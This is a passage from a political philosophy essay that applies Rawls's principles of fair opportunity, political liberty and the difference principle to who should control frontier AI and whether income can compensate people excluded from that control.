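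Rough weights are still enough for some decisions. Almost any reasonable weight on authority would justify a veto for an elected panel if it cost each resident 100 dollars a year, and almost none would justify a right to comment that cost them half their income. The choice between concentrated and shared control falls between these cases. Residents whose weights on authority ranged from 0.5 to 0.7 could agree to share control without settling the exact figure, but if their careful estimates ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, some would have to live under an arrangement they thought unjust.

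### Whether unequal authority can give everyone more

Giving the directors more authority doesn't always leave the residents with less. An unequal division can sometimes give the people with the least authority more of it than they would have under an equal one. In that case, someone who refuses every trade between authority and money can still accept unequal shares.

If the residents decided everything about their AI systems by direct vote, and the company faced 2,000 decisions a year, each resident would have to vote five or six times a day, often on questions that took days to understand. Most people would stop voting or follow the advice printed on the ballot, and the staff who wrote the ballots would in effect decide. The residents would do better to elect a board, give it wide powers and keep the right to dismiss it.

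We might score the residents' authority at 10 under direct voting, where everyone formally has the same share. Under an elected board, the residents would have 40 and the board members 80. Under permanent directors, the residents would have 5 and the directors 100. The difference principle, applied to authority alone, would select the elected board, even though it is less equal than direct voting.

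Some unequal powers even give other people new powers. When an ombudsman can overrule the AI system that assesses mortgage applications, every applicant gains a right to have a refusal reviewed. The ombudsman has far more authority than any applicant, but the applicants' right to a review would be useless without that authority.

*Subjection to Authority in the Workplace (2024)* makes a related argument about managers. It holds that subjection to authority is unjust only when it lacks adequate justification, and that managerial authority can be understood as part of a division of labour, in which deciding who does what is one of the jobs somebody has to do. The same could be true of directing an AI company. But this argument, like the case for unified control, leaves open who should have the job. In the first invented country, no resident gave the job to the nine directors or can take it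 away from them.

Delegated authority counts as the residents' own only if they can take it back in practice. They need to know what the board has done, which is difficult if the company treats its safety tests as trade secrets. They also need to act in time, and an election every four years gives them little control over a model that the company replaces every six months.

Even if the residents dismiss the board promptly, they cannot undo every decision it made. If the board publishes a model's weights, the residents can elect new members who would have refused, but the new board cannot recall the copies. For irreversible decisions like this, a right to approve the decision beforehand gives the residents more authority than a right to dismiss the board afterwards.

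## The view that exclusion from AI's offices cannot be paid for

According to the opportunity view, no sum of money can justify unfairly shutting people out of the offices that control frontier AI. The view relies on fair equality of opportunity, which Rawls put ahead of the difference principle. On this view, a country must give people fair access to these offices before it may weigh authority against income.

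Rawls gave his main reason in a passage of *A Theory of Justice*. He granted that keeping some groups out of certain positions might benefit everyone, since the positions could still attract able people and encourage them to work harder. But he thought the people kept out would be right to feel unjustly treated "even though they benefited". They would miss out on both the external rewards of office and the self-realisation that comes from "a skillful and devoted exercise of social duties", which he called "one of the main forms of human good".

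Suppose the nine directors in the imaginary country choose their successors only from the graduates of one expensive boarding school. The graduates have known each other since they were eleven and work together so well that the yearly payment rises from 100,000 dollars to 110,000. A bus driver's daughter is as able and as keen as any of them, but she can never join the board. On Rawls's account, the extra 10,000 dollars does not make up for her exclusion.

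### The argument in steps

Rawls never set out a full argument for putting opportunity before income. The political scientist Robert Taylor (2004), in *Self-Realization and the Priority of Fair Equality of Opportunity*, pieced one together from Rawls's other remarks. He modelled it on the argument for the priority of liberty, which ranks goods by ranking the interests they serve. Applied to AI, it goes like this:

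1. People realise themselves by carrying out the duties of an office well, and they have a deep interest in doing so.
2. Unfair rules of access deny some people the chance.
3. Once people have met their basic needs, no extra income can substitute for self-realisation through work.
4. Fair access to offices therefore comes before income, and a society may not give up any of it for money.
5. The positions that control frontier AI are offices of this kind.
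6. No payment can therefore justify unfair access to them.

The first step draws on what Rawls called the Aristotelian Principle: other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities become more developed or complex. Nobody has time to develop every ability, so people specialise and take pleasure in each other's skills, as the members of an orchestra do. A chess club also allows this, but Taylor thought offices in governments, companies and universities were different because they take up most of their holders' time and provide their living.

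The third step has to justify the lexical priority that the fourth states. Rawls's passage shows that a benefit does not remove the complaint of the people kept out, but a complaint that remains can still be outweighed. A man whose airline sold his seat twice may still have a grievance after accepting 500 dollars, though most people would think the money settled the matter. Without the third step, the daughter's loss of access would be weighed against her income, and a large enough payment could outweigh it.

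Taylor admitted that Rawls never says consumption cannot substitute for self-realisation. He added the claim himself, arguing that growing skill keeps life from becoming dull while growing consumption tends to end in boredom. That may be true of buying more possessions, but money also buys time, and a woman with 110,000 dollars a year could spend ten years learning the cello. *Taking Self-Realization Seriously* (Loi 2013) concludes that Rawlsians who care about self-realisation should stop treating careers as special and should value income as a means to self-realisation.

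Taylor's contrast between an office and a chess club is also weaker in the imaginary country. People there live on the yearly payment and many have no job, so a club could take up as much of their time as an office once did.

### How people reach AI's governing offices

Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity includes a formal requirement that posts bringing superior advantages should be open to all applicants and go to the most qualified, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* describes it. The principle also rules out advantages that come from a person's class of origin. The routes to control over AI can fail either requirement.

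Founders get their positions by starting a company rather than applying to one. Special voting stock, like that of Anthropic's founders, can keep them in control. Even if the law lets anyone start an AI developer, a fair chance of doing so also depends on schooling, on being able to live without a salary for a year or two, and on knowing investors. The breach of fair opportunity would be clearest if founders left their voting shares to their children, who would then hold the office by birth. Taylor lists inheritance taxes and limits on bequests among the measures that fair opportunity requires.

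A founder has one defence that Rawls allows, because he accepted an inequality of opportunity if it enlarges the opportunities of people who have fewer. She might show that she would never have started the company without secure control, and that it has since opened 3,000 research posts to people who would otherwise have had no such chance. This would justify her control only as long as those posts depended on it. She could not justify her control by showing that the company pays everyone an extra 10,000 dollars.

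Directors who choose their successors from among their friends do not hold an open competition. The nomination and confirmation of commissioners under Senator Sanders's bill would be more public, but could still favour people the president's circle knows. Published criteria and a call for candidates would help both the board and the commission meet the formal requirement, without giving anyone outside them a vote.

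Hiring can satisfy formal equality of opportunity without satisfying fair equality of opportunity. Suppose a developer has ten junior posts that lead to senior ones, and there are 1,000 young people born with equal potential and equally willing to work, 100 of them from rich families. If six of the posts go to those 100, each of them has a 6 per cent chance, while each of the other 900 has a chance of about 0.4 per cent. With fair opportunity, the rich would get one of the ten posts on average. The interviewers may have honestly picked the best-prepared candidates, in which case the unfairness arose years earlier, in the schools.

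Wealth may not secure an office in AI, since even very large shareholders may have no general vote. An investor who does get a board seat through her money has not had to show that she is the best candidate.

Exclusion by nationality is harder to judge because Rawls worked out his principles for a single society. A law that reserved posts at an AI safety agency for citizens would not breach fair opportunity as he stated it, but rejecting a naturalised citizen because of her birthplace would. An engineer in Nairobi might be affected every day by an American model and be better qualified than anyone on the developer's board, yet Rawls's principle gives her no claim to a seat. This is a serious gap when developers sell the same model in many countries.

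### Whether access should come before income

The philosopher Richard Arneson attacked the priority of opportunity in a 1999 paper. *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* quotes his complaint that society may not spend anything on raising the worst-off group's income if the same money could improve equality of opportunity "even by the tiniest fraction". In his view, Rawls put fairness to the talented above fairness to the worst off.

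The objection is easy to see in the case of AI's offices. Suppose a training scheme for gifted children from poor families costs two billion dollars a year and raises their chance of reaching one of a country's top AI posts from one in twelve million to one in ten million. The same money would give each of the ten million poorest residents 200 dollars. Lexical priority requires the scheme, even though most of those residents don't want to run an AI company. The example is a little unfair to Rawls, since good training would open many other careers too, but lexical priority would require the scheme even if it opened none.

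Taylor replied to part of this worry. He thought opportunity takes priority only once a society has the resources to make opportunities usable, because people who are cold or hungry cannot develop their skills. This addresses the worry for the poorest residents of a poor country, but not for the poorest residents of a rich country who would rather have the 200 dollars.

*In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* gives a better reply, using a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Pogge. Design priority concerns what a fully just society would be like, while implementation priority concerns which reforms should come first. Rawlsians need only design priority, so a government could pay the 200 dollars this year and leave the training scheme until later if the poor were badly off and the unfairness in access were small.

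Under this distinction, a government can make payments before it reforms the unfair route into office without treating them as compensation. The route remains unjust until it is reformed, however generous the payments are. But a government that postponed the reform every year would in practice be trading fair opportunity for money, which the opportunity view forbids, so defenders of the view also need some limit on delay.

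Rawls himself became unsure about the priority. In a footnote to his restatement, he reported the criticism that it is too strong and wrote that he did not know whether a weaker priority, or a weaker principle, would be better. If the priority were replaced by a heavy weight on fair access, some payment could outweigh the daughter's exclusion, and the opportunity view would become a version of the index view.

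Shiffrin (2004), in *Race, Labor, and the Fair Equality of Opportunity Principle*, thought Rawls had ranked opportunity too low. She found no sustained argument in his work for placing it between the basic liberties and the difference principle, and she argued that the reasons for ranking it above income also support ranking it nearer to the liberties. Work is often closer than money to what people find worthwhile. It takes up much of their time and brings them into lasting contact with others. It is also the usual way for able people to contribute to social cooperation, so a fair chance at it helps to mark them as equals.

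Arneson objected that people differ in how much they value satisfying work. Shiffrin answered that they also differ in how much they value civil liberties, which some would happily trade for cash. Parties in the original position are protecting people's ability to form and change their aims, not guessing what they themselves will want.

Shiffrin also imagined racist workers who would produce more if they could discriminate in providing their services, with other people giving the surplus to the victims. She thought this might satisfy the difference principle, but that permitting it on such grounds was unthinkable. Similarly, a developer might bar an ethnic minority from its board and pay every member of the minority 5,000 dollars a year. The offer would be insulting, even at 50,000 dollars, because the money would not change the lower rank that the rule assigns them.

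Equal standing explains this case better than self-realisation does. Under a fair system, the bus driver's daughter would have had roughly one chance in four million of becoming one of the nine directors. Closing the board takes away only that chance, and she may realise herself just as fully by becoming a surgeon. But her complaint about being treated as an inferior is no weaker because there are so few seats. *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* similarly argues that Jackie Robinson's first season, which broke the colour bar in major league baseball, was a gain for justice even if it did nothing for the incomes of the poorest Americans.

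### An ideal that citizens dispute

Rawls's later theory, political liberalism, requires principles that citizens can accept despite their different religions and philosophies. It is doubtful whether a claim about the unique value of skilled work can meet that standard. A nun may regard ambition for office as a temptation, and a father may value his job mainly because it pays for evenings at home. Arneson argued that because Rawls's theory does not rank people's views of the good, it has no basis for placing meaningful work above the things money can buy.

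Taylor granted that the ideal involves a weak kind of perfectionism, the view that society should favour certain forms of human excellence. He replied that developing one's skills is part of autonomy, like choosing one's aims, because both require people to master their immediate impulses. He drew on Kant, who held that people have a duty to develop their capacities.

The nun may care as little for Kant's philosophy as for ambition. An endorsement of Taylor's later book, *Reconstructing Rawls*, describes it as a call to give Rawls's theory a comprehensive Kantian foundation, meaning one that relies on a whole moral philosophy. Such a foundation may well be correct, but adopting it abandons the aim of political liberalism.

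Self-realisation is therefore too contested to support a public rule that no income can make up for its loss. Equal citizenship is a safer basis, since Rawls's theory already assumes it. *In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* takes this approach, setting aside the Aristotelian Principle partly because it might conflict with political liberalism. Shiffrin likewise said that her main reasons depend only on the milder claim that people may reasonably have strong concerns about their access to work, not on work being the chief place where people realise themselves.

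### Ten controllers chosen fairly

Suppose a country has 100 million citizens, all equally able and willing to control its frontier AI systems, and it chooses ten citizens to do so by a fair draw. Each citizen has a one in ten million chance of being chosen, which neither family nor friends can improve. The draw fully satisfies fair equality of opportunity, yet the ten make every decision about the systems for everyone else.

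Once access is fair, the difference principle applies, and the government may offer those 99,999,990 people a larger income in return for having no say. The opportunity view forbids compensating people with money for closed access, but not for having no share of control. If the imaginary country adopted a similar draw for its nine seats, the neighbour would almost certainly lose, and he would have no further complaint under this view.

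He might appeal to the third step of Taylor's argument. If no income can substitute for self-realisation through office, it seems that the losers of a fair draw cannot be compensated either. Loi raised the same kind of objection about talent. Fair equality of opportunity lets the naturally gifted take the most complex work, so people with less talent may miss the self-realisation it brings, and by Taylor's premise their incomes cannot make up for it. Loi argued that the premise therefore supports arranging complex and responsible work for the benefit of those who have least of it, rather than fair opportunity.

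One could reply that nature makes some people unable to do complex work, whatever society does. Loi answered that society could spend more on educating the less talented, as Rawls recognised, even though the second principle does not require it. The reply does not apply to the draw, because all 100 million citizens are equally able.

A defender of the opportunity view then faces a dilemma. If income cannot replace self-realisation through office, even a fair draw leaves nearly everyone who enters it uncompensated. If it can, the third step no longer explains why the boarding school's monopoly is wrong. She could say that the losers will find other offices, but the bus driver's daughter might find one too. She could instead appeal to equal standing, since a rule that favours one school marks people as inferior and losing a fair draw does not. But that supports a claim to fair treatment in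 the competition for office, not the say in decisions that the neighbour wanted.

The draw might also become less fair over time. Paul Gomberg argues that giving children of every class equal opportunity would require abolishing the division of labour that prevents it. Controllers' children who heard about AI systems at home would grow up better prepared than their classmates, and after a generation the 100 million citizens might no longer be equally able.

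Drawing ten new controllers every year would help with this, but fair equality of opportunity does not require yearly draws, since a single fair draw for life would also satisfy it. Even with yearly draws, ten people would still decide for everyone else in any year.

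## The view that control over frontier AI is political power

On the political liberty view, neither a fair draw for the positions controlling AI nor a generous payment to everyone else can justify letting ten people decide for them, because the ten would hold political power that their fellow citizens don't share. Rawls's first principle protects equal political liberty and takes priority over both fair opportunity and the difference principle. Of the four views, this one has the strongest ground for rejecting compensation, since Rawls argued at length for the priority of liberty but came to doubt the priority of opportunity. Its most disputed premise is that control over AI is political power.

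### How control over AI could be political

In the imaginary country, the residents elect a parliament and the nine directors hold no public office. The directors could still make rules that others have to live under. If tenants did nearly all their writing and planning with the directors' system, and the directors made it refuse to help organise a rent strike, the refusal would work much like a law against rent strikes that parliament had never passed. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, borrows the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's term "technological management" for making unwanted behaviour impossible instead of punishing it. Tenants could not choose to break a rule enforced this way and take the consequences, as they could with a law.

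The directors could also influence what voters believe. Lazar points out that a tiny effect on each person can add up to a large one across a population. Suppose 30 million residents vote and one party would win by 50.2 per cent to 49.8. If the system's answers led one in 200 of that party's voters to switch sides, the other party would win by about 30,000 votes.

Those who control AI could use it to strengthen or replace the state's staff. A government that wants to jail its opponents normally needs police officers, clerks and judges, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems did this work, the government would need only the people who decide how the systems behave. Those people could also withdraw the systems from an elected government they disliked, which might then be unable to collect taxes.

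Rawls described coercive political power as the power of free and equal citizens as a collective body, so control over the state's staff is the clearest case of political power. Control over the rule about rent strikes is close to political power if tenants cannot avoid the rule. Influence over voters is harder to classify because newspapers and film stars have it too. The first principle covers such influence mainly through the fair value of the political liberties.

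### The fair value of the political liberties

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wrote that citizens need the means to inform themselves about political issues and a fair chance to put their own proposals on the agenda. Where richer people can control public debate, they gain more influence over legislation and tend to use it to protect their advantages. "Political power rapidly accumulates and becomes unequal," he wrote, and he thought constitutional governments had never seriously tried to correct this.

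In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*, Rawls distinguished a liberty from its worth, meaning how useful it is to the person who has it. Two people may both be free to travel, but that freedom is worth less to the one who can't afford the train fare. Rawls generally relied on the difference principle to address such inequalities, but he made an exception for the political liberties, whose worth must be roughly equal for all citizens "whatever their economic or social position". This requirement can therefore apply to the directors of a frontier AI company even if they earn no more than anyone else, because their position gives them influence that their income doesn't.

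Rawls made the exception because political life has limited space. A parliament has a fixed number of seats, so when some citizens gain influence over who fills them, others lose it. Higher incomes don't solve this. If the poorest residents gain 1,000 dollars each while a few rich ones gain ten million, the poorest can buy more food, but the rich can outbid them for political advertising more easily than before. Rawls thought the difference principle was probably not enough to stop richer citizens from combining to exclude poorer ones.

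Rawls refused to extend the guarantee to the other basic liberties. He thought doing so would be irrational if equal worth meant equal incomes, because it would ignore what social organisation and efficiency require. It would be superfluous, in his view, if equal worth meant a certain level of income for everyone, because of the difference principle. And it would divide society if equal worth meant giving people whatever their central aims required, since believers with a duty to make long pilgrimages would receive more public money than believers who pray at home.

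The political liberty view has to show that frontier AI affects politics in particular. AI may also affect worship, friendship and work, but those effects don't establish that everybody needs an equal say over it. If a minister can't get the system to write his sermons, for example, his religious liberty is at most less useful to him, and Rawls did not require society to make that liberty equally useful to everyone.

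The company's ownership of the systems cannot defeat a claim to political liberty, because owning means of production is not a basic liberty. Freedom of speech is a better defence, because it is also a basic liberty and the company might call its system's answers its own speech. Rawls accepted some regulation of speech and the press to protect the fair value of political liberty, but not restrictions on content. By that standard, a law could probably require a developer to serve all parties on the same terms, but could not forbid the developer's system from criticising the government.

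### Edmundson's argument for public ownership

Rawls thought his principles could be satisfied either by a property-owning democracy or by liberal socialism, under which society owns the means of production and firms still compete in markets. Edmundson (2014), in *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, argued that Rawls's own premises support only liberal socialism. His argument has six steps:

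1. The first principle guarantees the fair value of the political liberties.
2. Economic advantages tend to become political influence, which people use to gain further advantages. Edmundson called this the "fact of domination".
3. Rules that try to insulate politics from wealth are likely to leak, because the wealthy can use their influence to weaken them.
4. The authors of a constitution should not take avoidable risks with fair value, so they should not leave the matter to a later legislature.
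5. Public ownership of the means of production removes the risk, and people can easily check whether it is in place.
6. A just constitution therefore requires public ownership.

Edmundson's argument applied only to the "commanding heights" of the economy, a phrase he traced to Lenin, so a village bakery could stay private. In a shorter statement of the argument, *The philosophical case for socialism*, he asked why free and equal citizens would risk "being dominated economically, and then politically" by private owners.

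He also separated control from income. Citizens would have an equal right to help set the overall direction of the public industries, though not to take part in their routine management, and citizens' incomes could still differ under the difference principle. This is nearly the reverse of the Windfall Clause, which would spread income from AI and leave control with the developer.

The first step is Rawls's own view. The second needs some adjustment for the imaginary country, where the directors are no richer than anyone else. A mine owner who wants to influence an election must first buy a newspaper or fund a party, whereas the directors already run the system that voters consult. Whether control turns into political influence is an empirical question, but if it does, the directors could gain that influence without needing wealth.

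As evidence of leaks, Edmundson cited United States Supreme Court decisions, from *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976 to *McCutcheon* in 2014, that stopped legislatures from securing the fair value of the political liberties by regulating political money. AI could add more leaks, for instance if an election commission relied on an AI company's system to check whether that company had obeyed the rules. But a leaky rule may still do some good, and a constitution could entrench campaign rules as firmly as public ownership.

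The fourth step is sound but incomplete, because public ownership also has risks. In *John Rawls had good reason to be a reticent socialist*, Cowen (2019) objected that socialists have yet to answer the economist James Buchanan's work on the difficulties of making decisions outside markets, which matter more as states take on more economic tasks. Rawls himself wanted political parties under liberal socialism to be independent of government control and bureaucratic power. A ruling party could misuse a public railway to reward its friends with jobs and contracts, but it could misuse a public AI developer to slant the answers voters receive and replace the officials who refuse its orders. Someone cautious who was drafting a constitution might fear this misuse of AI more than private control.

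It is also easier to verify that the public owns an AI developer than that the public controls it. Parliament could own every share in a developer while a dozen engineers privately decided what its systems will not do.

It may be unclear whether frontier AI belongs to the commanding heights. In his 2017 book on Rawls, Edmundson defined the major means of production as those that everyone depends on for a full, if ordinary, productive life. *John Rawls Reticent Socialist*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that this definition seems to leave out Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Facebook, although their largest owners have an outsize ability to affect the political agenda. Edmundson partly conceded that the definition leaves these companies out.

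Frontier AI would meet Edmundson's definition in an economy where nobody could do a job without it. It meets the definition less well in the imaginary country, where AI systems do most of the work and many residents have no job in which to use them. The definition could therefore exclude AI just when its controllers had become most powerful. Edmundson could instead select industries for public ownership by the danger they pose to political liberty. But people might then disagree about which industries qualify, and his argument would lose much of the clarity that made it appealing.

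His argument gives a good reason to settle in the constitution who controls politically powerful industries, but not to assume that the government is the safest owner.

Another political philosopher, Joshua Cohen, suggests a link between AI and the first principle that does not depend on ownership. Rawls wanted political procedures to mirror the fair representation of persons in the original position. According to Edmundson, Cohen thinks they should instead mirror ideal deliberation, in which citizens reason together as equals. By Cohen's standard, an AI system that kept some arguments from most voters would damage the political process even if every party had the same funding. This standard gives clearer support to requiring developers to disclose how their systems select information than to giving citizens a vote on training.

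Edmundson adds that Cohen, unlike Rawls, seems to demand that workers manage their own firms. At an AI developer, this would give a say to the employees but not to the neighbour, who doesn't work there.

### Good results and proper authority

The directors might point out that their systems help doctors cure diseases, that the payments arrive on time, and that most of the rules are sensible. Lazar argues that good results are not enough to justify power over other people, which he defines as the ability to significantly affect someone's interests, options, beliefs or desires. This power is a greater concern when its effects are larger, when it extends to more of a person's life, or when fewer people hold it over more people. Lazar thinks all such power raises presumptive objections, because it can limit people's freedom, place some above others and prevent a community from making decisions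 about its shared life.

To answer these objections, the people who hold power must use it for good ends, in the right way, and with proper authority. Using it in the right way includes treating like cases alike, giving reasons that people can understand, and letting them contest decisions and remove officials who persistently misbehave. What counts as proper authority varies with the institution, but the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that authority over it comes from those people.

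Lazar's example is smartphone contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic. The apps worked well only with a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. Lazar argues that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, whether or not the companies struck the right balance.

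A yearly payment of 100,000 dollars is a good result, and 200,000 would be better, but neither would give the neighbour a way to contest the directors' decisions or show that anyone with the authority to appoint the directors had done so. The payment would address a complaint about how the benefits are shared, which is different from his complaint.

Lazar nevertheless accepts that enough good might override the objections without resolving them. The neighbour could have a real grievance and still have to live with it, so Lazar's argument does not by itself rule out compensation. Ruling out any amount of compensation requires Rawls's priority of liberty, which covers much less than Lazar's account of power. A lender's scoring system has power over borrowers in Lazar's sense, but borrowers who have no say in its design have not necessarily lost a political liberty. The two arguments support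 each other when the control is political, because Lazar explains why a grievance remains despite a good result and Rawls gives a reason not to let money override it.

### When safety could justify less political liberty

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls accepted that a bill of rights or judicial review may limit political liberty by restricting majority rule, if it makes people's other liberties more secure. "At no point is there a reference to compensating economic and social benefits," he wrote of this kind of justification. He required a similar justification for unequal political liberty.

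Rawls illustrated this with John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He compared government to a ship, whose passengers let the captain steer because he knows more than they do and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. Rawls granted that if government were like this, unequal votes might be perfectly just.

The directors' best defence has the same form. If the residents might vote to release a system that criminals could use to shut down the courts, their liberties might be safer with a small board in charge. This could justify keeping the system's weights strictly secret and letting the directors stop a dangerous release at once. It would not justify letting them choose their own successors or decide which party's questions the system answers, unless these powers also protected the residents' liberties. The residents would also need some reason to trust the directors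 as passengers trust a captain, and it is hard to have one without seeing the safety tests.

An independent central bank has delegated authority, unlike the nine directors, because a legislature creates the bank, sets its aims and can change its charter. The bank is therefore not a counterexample, even though its unelected officials set interest rates for the whole country, largely for economic reasons.

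### Whether campaign and media rules would be enough

Rawls's proposals for protecting the fair value of the political liberties include public funding of elections, limits on campaign contributions and more even access to the media, none of which requires the public to take over companies. For AI, a law might ban political donations by developers, give every party's staff the same access to the systems, and require that tests of how the systems describe the candidates be published. If such rules worked, the directors could keep control without threatening the fair value of these liberties. The neighbour's remaining complaint would then fall under the second principle, where a larger income might answer it.

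This objection is good when the worry is about public information. Edmundson expects the rules to work imperfectly, and Rawls only assumed that workable rules could be found, but neither point shows that the rules must fail.

The objection is weaker where the directors' power does not depend on elections. After a perfectly fair election, the new government might still need the directors' systems to collect taxes and dispatch the police. Tenants still could not plan their rent strike. To make the government independent of the directors, the law would have to let officials run the systems without the company's permission, or ensure that they could switch to another supplier. Letting officials run the systems would transfer some of the company's control to the state, so the objection would no longer be a reason to leave control where it is.

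### Firms that only influence politics

A carmaker that threatens to move abroad may get its taxes cut, and a supermarket that closes a warehouse may change the result in a marginal constituency. If every effect on politics counted as political power, Rawls's first principle would govern nearly all large businesses. Defenders of the political liberty view need to explain why an AI developer could be different.

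*Subjection to Authority in the Workplace* distinguishes operational authority from subordinating authority. A conductor's authority over an amateur violinist is merely operational, because the violinist can leave the orchestra without losing anything essential. Authority is subordinating when people have to follow it to avoid unacceptable consequences. The article uses this distinction to explain how employment subjects workers to authority, but the distinction also shows how a supermarket, whose customers can leave, differs from a developer whose system runs the courts and the police.

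Unavoidable power is not always political. The only employer in a remote town, for example, may have subordinating authority over its workers without governing anyone else. Unavoidable power is plausibly political only if it also sets terms that citizens would normally settle by law, or gives its holder leverage over the government or elections. By this test, each of the five decisions that make up control over AI is political only in some circumstances.

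| Decision | A political case | An ordinary commercial case |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Preparing a system to replace police officers who can refuse orders | Improving a system's translation of recipes |
| Release | Supplying a new surveillance system to the ruling party alone | Bringing out a new drawing tool |
| Behaviour | Setting the standards a court's system applies to bail | Choosing the tone of a writing assistant |
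| Access | Denying one party a system that its rivals use | Setting a discount for large customers |
| Shutdown | Withdrawing the only system that can run the tax office | Retiring a model that has good replacements |

The same board could therefore hold political power over one decision and ordinary commercial authority over another. Its power could also become less political if a competitor appeared and the tax office could change suppliers. This makes the political liberty view harder to apply, but a legislature could list the uses, such as policing, courts and elections, in which developers may not decide alone. Under the view, compensation could not then justify excluding people from those decisions, and the second principle would govern all others.

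### The redundancy objection

If control over frontier AI is political power, it may not need to be classified among the powers and prerogatives of offices, because Rawls's first principle already seems to cover it. The classification therefore looks redundant in the most important cases. Control that isn't political may be a prerogative of office, but income can sometimes compensate for the lack of it. Classifying control as a prerogative doesn't rule out compensation in either case.

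But this argument confuses a political liberty with a political office. The first principle does not require a voter and a finance minister to have equal authority. In the restatement, Rawls described the political process as a public facility whose rules control who enters positions of authority. Citizens have a fair and roughly equal claim to use the facility, even though only some of them hold those positions. He could therefore count the authority of political offices as a primary good separate from the political liberties.

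The same division applies to AI. Suppose the residents win the right to elect and dismiss the nine directors, with rules that protect the fair value of their votes. The neighbour then has the same political liberty as everyone else, but the directors still decide which requests the systems refuse. Somebody has to settle how many decisions the directors may make alone and whether local panels should make others. Once the residents' political liberties are secure, these are largely questions about how to distribute the prerogatives of office, so control over AI still needs its place among those prerogatives.

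The category is also needed where the political argument fails. If several developers compete and the government can easily switch between them, each board's control may be merely economic, but its directors still have authority that other people lack. Someone who relied on the first principle alone would have to ignore this difference when judging how well off people are, and would again count only their incomes.

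The redundancy objection is correct about compensation, though. The neighbour's exclusion from political power would be unjust however much he was compensated, because the first principle gives him an equal political liberty. That would be true even if Rawls had never mentioned the powers of offices, and adding control over AI to the list of primary goods does not strengthen the conclusion.

The political argument also supports a more modest claim for the neighbour. Forty million people cannot share nine seats, but they can all have an equal say in who fills them and what powers go with them. The neighbour could not sell his say, even if he would rather have the money. But once the residents had this say, they could vote to close the AI panel at his local clinic and divide the savings among themselves.

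## What parties behind the veil of ignorance would choose

The neighbour knows he will never be one of the nine directors, and the directors know they already are, so each has an obvious reason to favour some rules about AI over others. Behind the veil of ignorance, none of them would know their position, which seems to offer a quick way to decide among the four views. On this argument, anyone might turn out to be powerless, so everyone would cautiously insist on spreading control over AI widely, however much income they had to give up.

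That argument assumes that the difference principle is a rule for playing safe and that people behind the veil choose arrangements for AI directly. Rawls rejected both ideas. The argument also assumes that spreading control is the safe option, but whether it is depends on how well several bodies sharing control would handle an emergency.

### Principles first, institutions later

Rawls understood the maximin rule, which favours playing safe, as a rule for choice under great uncertainty, whereas the difference principle is a principle of justice. He avoided calling the difference principle the maximin criterion, partly because the name might suggest that the main argument for it assumes an extreme fear of risk. A hiker who packs for the worst weather in the forecast is following the maximin rule, but her choice has nothing to do with justice. A habitual gambler could accept the difference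 principle because he thinks people who gain more owe a justification to people who gain less. So if the maximin rule favoured some way of controlling AI, that would not show that the difference principle required it.

The parties in the original position would choose principles rather than compare ways of controlling AI. They don't know how rich their society is or whether it has computers. Rawls described three later stages at which people apply the principles, learning more at each one.

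| Stage | What people decide | What they know | A question about AI for that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | Principles of justice | General theories of society and psychology | Whether money can ever justify unequal political liberty |
| Constitutional convention | The powers of government and citizens' basic rights | Also their society's resources, economy and political culture | Whether elected bodies must control the AI systems that run the courts |
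| Legislature | Laws and economic policies | The full range of general economic and social facts | Who should decide when a company may release an ordinary product |
| Application to cases | Particular disputes | Everything, including who they are | Whether a director broke the release rules |

Delegates and legislators still do not know their own places in society. The first principle is the main standard for the constitutional convention, and the second applies in the legislature. Under the political liberty view, the constitution should therefore settle who controls the systems that run the courts and the police. Under the index view, a legislature can decide this and may weigh income against control over AI. The legislature also decides on fair access to offices in AI, but that access takes priority over income.

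Rawls expected less agreement at the legislative stage. Breaches of equal liberty are often plain from the public rules, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether an economic policy satisfies the difference principle. If the principles permit several laws, each is just as long as a legislature passes it as a just constitution authorises. One country might let a single board decide whether to release drawing tools and another might require three boards to decide, without either acting unjustly.

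The stage also affects whether people can be compensated. Under the difference principle, the legislature can compensate people for having less authority and wealth than others, but the constitutional convention is not allowed to offer anyone money in place of an equal liberty.

### When playing safe is reasonable

Rawls did not recommend the maximin rule for most decisions. He thought it plausible when a situation has three features:

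1. People cannot know how likely the possible circumstances are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care little, if at all, about what they might gain above the minimum that the rule guarantees them.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

The first condition holds completely in the original position, because the veil hides all likelihoods. It holds less well at the constitutional convention, where delegates would know something about how companies and governments have used power. Rawls wanted estimates of probability to have some basis in known facts, though he did not insist on statistics. A long record of monopolists raising their prices would presumably justify predicting that the next one will. There is no comparable record of people who command systems that can do most of a country's work, and evidence from lesser kinds of power supports only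 a rough guess.

A rough guess might still be enough if the residents' good and bad luck evened out over time. The economist Francis Edgeworth argued in the nineteenth century that maximising total utility on every occasion would probably serve each person best in the long run. Rawls replied that this could be true only if a society made many decisions whose effects were small, short-lived and fairly independent. He gave the counterexample of removing old tariffs on imported food, which could permanently change the relative positions of landowners and industrial workers. Giving nine people control of the systems that collect taxes and dispatch the police fits those conditions even less, since it could influence nearly every later decision.

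According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later gave the first condition only a minor role and relied mainly on the other two. A developer's credible estimate of its own trustworthiness, say 95 per cent, would therefore not defeat the case for caution.

The second condition, that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, fits AI least well. A woman who is sure of her liberties, a decent income and some say in public decisions may not much mind whether she gets 60,000 dollars a year or 90,000. But a man with kidney disease may care a great deal whether a fast-moving developer finds a treatment in two years or a slower one in ten. If frontier AI can produce gains like that, people have good reason to want more than the minimum, and some might rationally accept a risk to get it.

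The third condition is easier to meet. Directors who controlled the state's staff could jail their critics, and the residents might have no way of removing them. Rawls thought people should enter only agreements they could keep even if the worst happened, and he called the difficulty of keeping such agreements the strains of commitment. However favourable the odds looked, a person behind the veil could hardly promise in good faith to keep supporting the directors if they jailed him.

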